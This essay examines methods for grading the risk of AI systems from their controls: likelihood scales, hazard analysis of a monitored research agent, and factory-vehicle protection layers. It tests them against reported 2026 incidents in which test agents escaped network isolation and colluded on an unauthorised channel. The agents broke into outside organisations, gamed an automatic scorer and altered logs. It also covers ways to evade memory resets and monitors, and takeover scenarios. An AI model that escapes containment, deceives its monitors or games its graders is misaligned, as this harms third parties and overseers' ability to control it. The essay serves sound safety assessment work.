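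The likelihood levels mostly go down by factors of ten. LL-8, the highest, covers chances of 1 in 10 or more, and LL-1 covers those from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. LL-0 covers chances below 1 in a trillion, so a chance of 1 in a billion doesn't fit any level.

Assessors using this procedure list safeguards among their assumptions at the start, and later use evidence about those safeguards to estimate how likely individual steps are. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team that gets past a safety filter in 30 per cent of its attempts. The assessor considers how closely the test resembles the scenario, then records the 30 per cent as partial evidence for the step where someone gets round the model's safety guidelines.

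The following example uses that figure and three invented ones to estimate the chance that, within a year, someone uses a chatbot to attack a hospital's computers and causes at least 20 deaths.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The model is able to plan the attack | 50% |
| Someone tries to use it for this during the year | 20% |
| That person gets past the safety filter | 30% |
| The attack then causes at least 20 deaths | 2% |

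Multiplying these gives 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700, which is LL-5. Without the filter, the chance would be 1 in 500, or LL-6. The filter lowers the likelihood by one level and the overall risk from 4 to 3 on the framework's scale of 0 to 9.

That credit depends on the attacker trying only once. If the attacker can make ten attempts and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the attacker has a 97 per cent chance of getting past the filter at least once. The chance of the whole scenario rises to about 1 in 515, almost the same as with no filter. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how many opportunities each step has during the period. An assessor who copied the red team's figure into the spreadsheet without considering this would give the filter far too much credit.

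Even the figure for ten attempts could be too low, because attackers learn from one another. Once someone publishes a reliable way round the filter, any attacker can use it, and the red team's 30 per cent no longer applies. By contrast, if a relief valve fails once in 100 demands, describing its weakness online doesn't make it fail more often.

Assessors could also count the same safeguard twice. Suppose they test the chatbot with its filter on and it plans the attack successfully in only a few trials. If they use that result for the first step and then multiply by 30 per cent for the filter, they have counted the filter in both steps. They should either test the chatbot without the filter for the first step or treat the two steps as one.

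Unlike Leveson's ranks or the mitigation effectiveness scores, this procedure gives no credit for a safeguard's type. The assessor assigns whatever probability they can justify, whether the safeguard is a design change or an alert. This avoids arbitrary points, and a team can test some of the steps directly. But somebody still has to estimate a probability for every step, including the chance that anyone will attempt the attack, and testing the model provides little evidence about that chance.

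The framework provides familiar examples to help assessors choose a level, but some are listed at the wrong level. The chance of rolling a double six three times in a row is 1 in 46,656, yet the table lists it under LL-6, which covers 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The table also puts a straight flush in poker one level above four of a kind, although four of a kind is more than ten times as likely. An assessor who judged a scenario "about as likely as three double sixes" and wrote LL-6 would overstate its chance by a factor of at least 46.

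For each part of the system, the final report shows the highest risk level among the scenarios, so several mild scenarios can't hide a severe one. However, this level doesn't account for the number of scenarios. If ten separate scenarios each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening in a year, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 200, which is one likelihood level higher than any of them alone. A second table in the report counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the higher combined likelihood.

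Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective, hard to validate and perhaps not fully reproducible. They argue that broad bands with written reasons are still a better basis for decisions than calling an event "plausible". They are right that written reasons make an estimate easier to challenge, but the reasons don't make it accurate. The published spreadsheet was also an early version that had only begun user testing. The teams that analysed the ammonia plant produced likelihood estimates that differed by factors of thousands for some accidents, even though they had failure data for much of the equipment. Teams assessing a new AI system will probably have less data, so a single team's likelihood level deserves little confidence until other teams have repeated the work.

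### Looking for gaps between AI safeguards

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) focuses on finding the scenarios. It applies STPA to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The agent can read and write files and browse the web, and the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent not to send secret code to outsiders.

In this setup, a less capable but trusted model checks the agent's work, and a second copy of the agent rates how suspicious the work looks. A human auditor inspects doubtful cases. Other software clears the agent's memory between tasks, and a team of developers can shut the agent down.

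Mylius asks how each of these actions could become unsafe and selects four answers for closer study. The developers might be slow to shut the agent down after it tries to send out code. The memory reset might not clear everything. The auditor might report that malicious work is trustworthy. The agent might save information in local files and read it back after its memory is cleared.

An agent can get round the memory reset, even when it works perfectly, by leaving itself notes in the saved files. Without the search, an assessor might grade the reset as a strong control because it is built into the design and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The agent has to save code in those files to do its job, so the designers can't simply remove its access. They would have to detect hidden notes among legitimate work, which is a weaker kind of control on Leveson's ranking.

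The analysis also raises doubts about how many of the checks are independent. Mylius notes that the second copy of the agent might collude with the first. Even without collusion, two copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems, as the two navigation units on Ariane 5 shared a fault. An assessor should give the second copy little or no credit for catching deliberate deception by the first.

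None of STPA's four stages assigns a likelihood. Analysts record which hazards each unsafe action could lead to, which helps them set priorities, but they don't estimate how often the action would happen. An assessor could use Leveson's ranks to order Mylius's scenarios.

Searching for scenarios takes a moderate amount of work. Mylius cites a Google pilot study in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Finding the defects earlier could reportedly have prevented at least four major incidents, though that judgement was made in hindsight. The pilot suggests that a large technology company has the resources to search for scenarios this way.

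### Four layers around a factory vehicle

A presentation from the science division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies layer of protection analysis to an AI system. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, takes a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials between machines in a factory. It follows no fixed track, and an AI system steers it using cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers. (His slides state that they don't necessarily reflect the regulator's policy.)

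In one scenario, the vehicle makes a navigation error because its surroundings have changed since its training (concept drift). Chambers assumes this would cause a collision once in ten years without protection, and he sets a target of no more than one in 100,000 years. He then credits four layers of protection.

| Layer | Chance of failure when needed | Chambers's comment on independence |
|---|---|---|
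| Software that detects unusual behaviour and puts the vehicle in a safe state | 1 in 10 | May fail along with the main AI if both learned from similar data |
| Operator who can override the vehicle remotely | 1 in 10 | May be tired or respond late |
| Second collision-avoidance system, based on LiDAR | 1 in 100 | Uses different sensors and algorithms, so shared failures are less likely |
| Hard-wired emergency stop that an operator has to press | 1 in 10 | Doesn't depend on the AI software |

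Multiplying the figures gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target. But the presentation concludes that assessors can't assume such layers are independent, because AI failures can spread from one piece of software to another.

Shared failures would raise the collision rate estimated in the table. The remote override and the emergency stop both need an operator to notice the danger and act in time. If the same person is responsible for both, they count as one layer, and the estimate becomes one collision in 100,000 years, which only just meets the target. If the anomaly detector learned from data similar to the vehicle's, the same change in surroundings could mislead both. Without any credit for the detector, the estimate is one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate.

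Most of the remaining protection comes from the LiDAR system, so the factory should test that first. About 300 realistic trials without a failure would support the figure of 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence. The trials should include the changed lighting, floors and obstacles that cause drift.

In a second scenario, a person steps in front of the vehicle. The worksheet assumes that this would cause a collision once in ten years without protection. Four layers of protection reduce the rate to once in 10 million years, and the target is once in a million years. If people in a busy factory stepped into the vehicle's path once a month in a way that required it to stop, the estimate would be about one collision in 83,000 years, which is 12 times the target rate. The factory can replace the once-in-ten-years guess by counting how often people step out.

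Chambers also rates the vehicle's failures using the older form of failure mode and effects analysis, which multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection. A path-planning fault that causes poor routes and erratic movement gets 7 × 4 × 6, or 168. An attack on the sensors that could make the vehicle miss a real obstacle gets 10 × 2 × 8, or 160, so it ranks lower despite having the highest possible severity. The attack's occurrence score of 2 would be too low if someone wanted to disrupt the factory.

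The figures in all these worksheets are illustrative, and Chambers calls the approach only a first step. The approach is still useful for a simple machine, because engineers can identify the layers and test most of them. Chambers recommends monitoring for drift throughout the vehicle's life, and warns that even reassessments triggered by particular events can miss some changes in an AI system's risk.

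### Capability thresholds, safety cases and the EU code

Developers of the most advanced models usually begin by asking what a model can do. Mylius reports that by September 2025 all of the leading companies had published safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. A threshold might be the ability to help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack, but it doesn't specify how likely such an attack is once the safeguards are in place.

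Yet a developer that releases a model above a threshold has to make that judgement. If it adds a filter, identity checks and monitoring, then concludes that the remaining risk is low, it has graded the risk from its controls, even if nobody used a likelihood scale. An outsider can check the grade only if the developer explains which scenarios it covers, what tests each safeguard passed, and whether "low" means a probability over a stated period or just a lower risk than before.

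The frameworks of that time gave outsiders little help with this. Mylius found that the frameworks that described how companies identify risks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise the frameworks for relying on broad risk categories, lacking measurable thresholds that would prevent loose interpretation, and typically depending on the developer's own evaluations. They are promoting an alternative, but their point about measurable thresholds is sound, because two companies with identical test results could reasonably choose different words if neither had defined its terms beforehand.

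Some researchers want developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the research agent, a safety case might claim that the monitors catch attempts to send out code, that the auditor recognises malicious work, and that the developers can shut the agent down in time. A safety case is more informative than a one-word grade because critics can challenge each claim separately. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single weak claim can undermine the whole argument, and that assessors may define the system's use too narrowly to make the argument manageable. Mylius adds that a safety case can't provide high assurance without a systematic search for hazards.

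A safety case can also contain probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that their risk estimates can support a safety case and that a safety case's claims about safeguards can support their estimates. If assessors did both for the same safeguard, the argument could become circular. For example, they might take the safety case's claim that a monitor catches 99 per cent of attempts, use it to calculate a low likelihood, and then cite that likelihood in the safety case as evidence that the monitor is good enough. Every figure should be traceable to a test, an incident or a named person's judgement.

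Regulators have also begun to ask for this kind of analysis. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, had sections on analysing systemic risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reporting on a model's safety and security. Wisakanto and colleagues present their procedure as a way to meet those requirements. They say AI regulations and standards often lack detailed methods for quantifying risk. If regulators ask for an analysis without specifying the method, one developer could submit a probability for each step and another a table like the one for Codex, and the regulators would struggle to compare them.

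## Whether the grades can cover AI failures nobody has seen

Some of the AI failures that worry researchers most, such as AI agents taking over the company that runs them, have never happened. A control-based grade needs no incident history, so it could in principle cover them, but how well it does so depends on how much of the danger has to pass through controls that people can inspect. In the summer of 2026, two AI developers reported that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and these accounts allow a first check of how much does.

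### Ordinary controls around an unusual system

An AI agent can do harm only through something outside itself, such as a network connection, a password, a payment system or a person who follows its advice. Many of these routes already have ordinary controls, including access rights, network isolation and human approval. An engineer can check whether an account can delete a database without knowing anything about the model that uses the account.

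Mylius makes a similar argument for applying STPA to AI. Interpreting a model's internals is still a research problem, but hazards also arise from events in the system around the model, where analysts can trace them. That system includes input filters, output monitoring, identity checks and incident response plans. He adds that these may interact in ways that nobody would notice by examining each one alone.

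Assessors don't need a true probability to decide what to fix. Suppose a company runs one agent on a machine with no network connection, and a similar agent on a connected machine whose operators read the logs once a week. Nobody knows the yearly chance that either agent will attack an outsider, but the connected one needs attention first.

Both arguments depend on the assumption that the controls are in place and as strong as the assessor thinks. That assumption was false in both cases that developers reported in 2026.

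### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in an environment designed to keep them off the internet, although they could get software through an internal service. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

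Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that communicated through an unauthorised channel, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

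Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation, with three organisations affected in all. The models had been told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment had left the connection open. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

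| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Control that the developer relied on | Network isolation, with access to an internal software service | Network isolation |
| Why it didn't prevent the event | Inadequate: agents found flaws in the service | Misconfigured: the machines had an open connection |
| Safeguards deliberately left off | Filters that block dangerous work in released models | Filters and monitoring that protect released models |
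| Human control | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop the run | Nobody noticed until a review in late July |
| Likelihood stated beforehand | None in OpenAI's description of the controls | None in Anthropic's account |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's models as operating under "reduced safeguards". Both developers had a reason to reduce safeguards, since a filter that blocks attacks would hide how well a model can carry them out. But doing so left them relying mostly on isolation.

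METR, which had studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, came closest to giving an earlier estimate of likelihood. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the method, which considers means, motive and opportunity. Opportunity depends on whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards, so it is partly a judgement about controls.

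METR warned about the right kind of failure. People had started the July agents but didn't know what the agents were doing together. However, METR didn't say what frequency it meant by "plausibly", so nobody can tell whether its estimate was too high or too low.

Anthropic also had a broad estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions, in high-stakes situations. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised this estimate from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic considers its own three incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, so even the earlier rating didn't measure how likely they were.

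These cases can show that a control can fail, but not how often such controls fail. They are a selected sample, because the public hears only about failures that somebody finds and discloses, and a developer that hasn't searched for failures has none to report. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

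The outside investigation was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, starting on 26 June, but write that they focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or check OpenAI's own report.

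Hindsight makes the failures look easier to prevent than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around that time. The alert of 27 June led staff to the agents' unauthorised channel. Judging the staff fairly would require knowing how many other alerts they investigated and rightly dismissed in those weeks.

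OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this one.

### One test environment, graded twice

In Anthropic's case, the grade can change a lot when the assessor looks at the actual set-up. The cause being graded is a model attacking a real organisation over the internet during a test. The table uses Leveson's four ranks, in which 1 is the strongest, but she hasn't graded this case herself.

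| Control | As designed | As set up |
|---|---|---|
| No internet connection | Rank 1: the model can't reach a real organisation | No rank: the connection was open |
| The models' safety training | Rank 2 at best | Rank 2 at best |
| Filters and monitoring from released models | No rank: deliberately left off | No rank: deliberately left off |
| Grade for the cause | Rank 1 | Rank 2 if the assessor credits the safety training, otherwise below rank 4 |

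How far the grade falls depends on whether the assessor counts safety training as a control. An assessor who grades controls by type could call it a design measure that makes attacks less frequent, which would lower the grade by only one rank. If the assessor doesn't count it, no control remains, and Leveson's ranks don't cover a cause without one. On Gregorian and Yoo's scale, the cause would move from Eliminated to Occasional if the training counts, or to Frequent if it doesn't.

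The grade should withhold credit for the safety training mainly because the training had to work when the models had a false description of their situation. A model that has learned not to attack real companies may still attack one that it takes for a simulation. The six break-ins alone don't prove that the training was useless, because Anthropic doesn't say how often a model found the open connection and left real systems alone, as it would have if the training worked.

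Rank 1 was too generous even for the original design. Leveson reserves it for causes that designers can eliminate with high assurance. Anthropic lists carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Without those checks, an assessor had no assurance that the isolation described to them existed.

Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If the unit is a run, that rate is Remote on the Department of Defense's suggested numbers, so Occasional and Frequent are both too high. The control-based grade is too high because it ignores how often a model has a reason to look beyond the test network. But one in 23,500 is an average over very different tests. Four of the six break-ins came from a single test, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real website's domain. The chance of a break-in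 on that test could have been far higher, because the conditions for this systematic failure were present every time the test ran.

Checking the set-up would have changed OpenAI's grade much less. Isolation that leaves access to a shared service belongs in rank 2, and the isolation was in place. The weakness was in the service, and someone would have had to attack the service to find it. An assessor therefore needs evidence that a control matches its design and separate evidence that it withstands an attack.

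### Failures missing from the list

A cause can't be graded until somebody has thought of it, and even specialists have trouble foreseeing what a new kind of system will do. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, describes five things she had wrong when she began, even though the break-in was already public. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and that they wanted the answers to their tests. In fact, hundreds had cooperated, and most had attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An assessor listing scenarios in June would have had even less information than Cotra did.

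Developers' own lists have the same weakness. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, examines six pathways to harm, including the model poisoning the training data of future models and secretly copying itself out of the company. None of the six fits a model that attacks a stranger's computers because it mistakes them for part of an exercise. That case would have to come under a final heading, "Other pathways", which takes up about a page.

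*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the argument in Anthropic's August report that the risk from anything outside the report's eight pathways is low. The difficulty is real, because strong controls on eight pathways are no evidence about a ninth that those controls don't cover.

The best reply is to grade the boundary that a failure has to cross, whatever its cause. A machine with no network connection stops a model whether it misunderstands its task, is cheating or has been tampered with. An assessor could have asked whether the software service gave the agents a way out, even without predicting their interest in the scorer.

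This reply fails when the harm doesn't cross any boundary. One pathway in Anthropic's report is a model that deliberately underperforms on safety research. Isolating the model from the internet wouldn't help, because the poor result goes to the person who asked for it. Wisakanto and colleagues sensibly recommend leaving ample room in an assessment for unforeseen risks, but assessors can't tell from the known controls how much room is enough.

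### Behaviour that the design doesn't fix

Developers can't work out from a trained model's design how it will behave, and further training can change that behaviour in ways they didn't intend. OpenAI found that during one training run for the main model in the July attack, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often. In some cases this probing had helped agents complete a task, so the training rewarded it.

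Anthropic's three models also behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison, but an assessor who had assumed that every model would stop on reaching a real target would have been wrong about two of the three.

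Khlaaf separates safety from alignment with human values because a system can cause harm while doing what its makers intended. Anthropic's models were trying to complete the exercise their testers had set, and Anthropic reports no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own.

An assessor can respond by giving the model's good behaviour no credit, much as the medical device standard's annex does with ordinary software, and grading only the controls around the model. Some of these controls can also remove the model's reasons to misbehave. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised channel. Removing unsolvable tasks would therefore be a useful control, and an outsider could check that they had been removed.

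Developers can also measure behaviour under fixed conditions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and supporting software from its released coding product. The model's tendency to compromise systems outside its task fell to less than 1 per cent of the earlier level. This is a large effect if other teams can repeat it, but so far the result is OpenAI's own and comes from one kind of test. A different task or a later model could give a very different figure.

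Grading only the surroundings becomes less useful as people give agents more to do. A test model can work without the internet, but an assistant that handles email has to be able to send it. The remaining controls have to separate good messages from bad ones, which is harder to do and to grade.

### A system that works against its controls

Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system can discover and exploit ways to fail that nobody knew about, so they consider the usual calculations from component failure rates insufficient. A control that has handled 30,000 ordinary demands without failing may still fail the first time a capable agent looks for a flaw in it, a risk that gas in a reactor doesn't pose.

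The July agents also altered some of the evidence that a human reviewer would use. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the record in some places showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases they saw were small in scale, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Cotra writes that the agents altered the investigators' own logs in places. These statements may refer to different logs, but an assessor can't credit a monitor without knowing which records the model can change.

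Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers have concluded better security controls alone won't prevent containment incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, a high grade for containment could be falsely reassuring unless the model's own behaviour also improves, and assessors find that behaviour the hardest part to grade.

The strongest answer comes from computer security, where assessors have always faced opponents who look for weaknesses. They can grade a control by how well it withstands an attacker of stated ability, for example "withstood this model for five days with full knowledge of the set-up". OpenAI plans to regularly have its own models attack its research environments to test whether the main protections hold. Tests like these are much better evidence of how well a control works than its type is.

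Such a grade is weak evidence of how the control would hold up against a model that is more capable than the attacker in the test, or that tries harder. Assessors also shouldn't count agents that share their discoveries as independent tests of the control, because together they are more like one attacker making many attempts. At the height of the July attack, 533 agents were active on the channel, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in and shared what they had learned.

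### Safeguards with a common weakness

OpenAI's test environment was designed to keep agents from connecting directly to the internet or communicating with one another, and to give them only limited rights on the software service. All three restrictions depended on that service, and many of the agents' workloads used the same login for it. When the agents found ways to misuse the service, the restrictions failed together.

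At Anthropic, the shared cause was a misunderstanding between two companies. It left the connection open and also made the models' instructions false, which probably weakened the effect of their safety training. The supposed isolation was also the justification for leaving off the filters. An assessor who multiplied separate failure probabilities for these safeguards would have produced a figure far too low.

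The same problems occur outside AI. Leveson gives the example of the Macondo oil well disaster, in which problems with the blowout preventer's design and maintenance defeated its redundancy. The usual checks for shared causes of failure could have revealed beforehand that OpenAI depended on one service. OpenAI now calls for multiple overlapping and independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks, and plans two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work.

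AI models that watch other AI models are harder to grade because related models may miss the same problems. OpenAI's plan includes automated monitors of this kind, which examine agents' reasoning and actions. Until somebody measures how often related models fail together (the shared fraction in the beta-factor model), an assessor should count related monitors as a single safeguard.

### Grades that go out of date

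Even an accurate grade only describes how well a control works against the models that exist when it is graded. OpenAI writes that its restrictions reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. On 8 May, an agent tried to use the software service to reach the internet and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. After a more serious compromise, OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, so a good grade for the rebuilt service would have been wrong within a day.

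A short review before use can also miss what a model will do later. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before employees could use it more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use inside the company.

Cotra expects rapid change to continue. At the end of August 2026, she wrote that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. This is one researcher's forecast, and agents might not do this even if they could. But if she is even roughly right, reviewing the grades once a year would be too slow.

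An assessor can partly address this by giving each grade an expiry date and naming the model it applies to. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for authorising a system repeatedly while it is in use, not just once before release. METR designed its assessment of AI companies to be repeated periodically, independent of product releases, which is useful because the main model in the July attack was never meant for release.

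The choice of warning signs matters as much as the date. Leveson argues that monitoring leaks, as chemical companies often do, wouldn't have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades. She would track the designers' assumptions instead. One assumption behind OpenAI's tests was that agents in separate runs couldn't cooperate, and evidence against it appeared in mid-May, about eight weeks before the break-in. If somebody had written the assumption down and checked it, the grade could have been withdrawn in time, though Cotra's surprise suggests that few people would have thought to write it down.

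Regrading also can't happen before somebody notices the change. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents date from April, but the company only found them in July. Until then, any grade based on the isolation would have looked sound.

### What assessors can grade, rank or not reach

Assessors can grade an AI failure nobody has seen if it would have to get past a control whose strength doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Examples are an agent deleting customer records from an account without deletion rights, and a test model reaching the internet from a machine with no connection. Someone has to check the actual set-up and try to defeat it, and the grade should name the model, the task and the date. Assessors can turn the grade into a probability only if testers can also repeat realistic attempts often enough to support the number.

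Filters, automated monitors, auditors and staff who approve an agent's actions all depend on noticing something. For failures controlled this way, the method can usually provide only a ranking. An assessor can reasonably rank a payment system in which a person must approve each transfer above one in which somebody reads a weekly log. But the on-call staff at OpenAI received an alert, found its source and let the run continue, and an assessor who knew only the type of control could not have estimated how often this happens. The ranking is still useful for deciding which safeguard to test or improve next.

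The method can't cover failures that no control applies to, such as a model giving subtly bad research advice that nobody can check. It also can't cover failures by a model far more capable than any that testers can use against its controls.

Grading from controls also can't cover a takeover of the kind Cotra fears, in which agents gradually compromise a company's security and monitoring while its staff hand over more of the work. Assessors could grade the controls against the early steps. Once the agents control the monitoring, however, its reports are no longer evidence that it works, so assessors should write "not graded" instead of "Improbable" for the later steps. Under the Department of Defense's rules, nobody could then accept the risk, and the program couldn't expose people to it.
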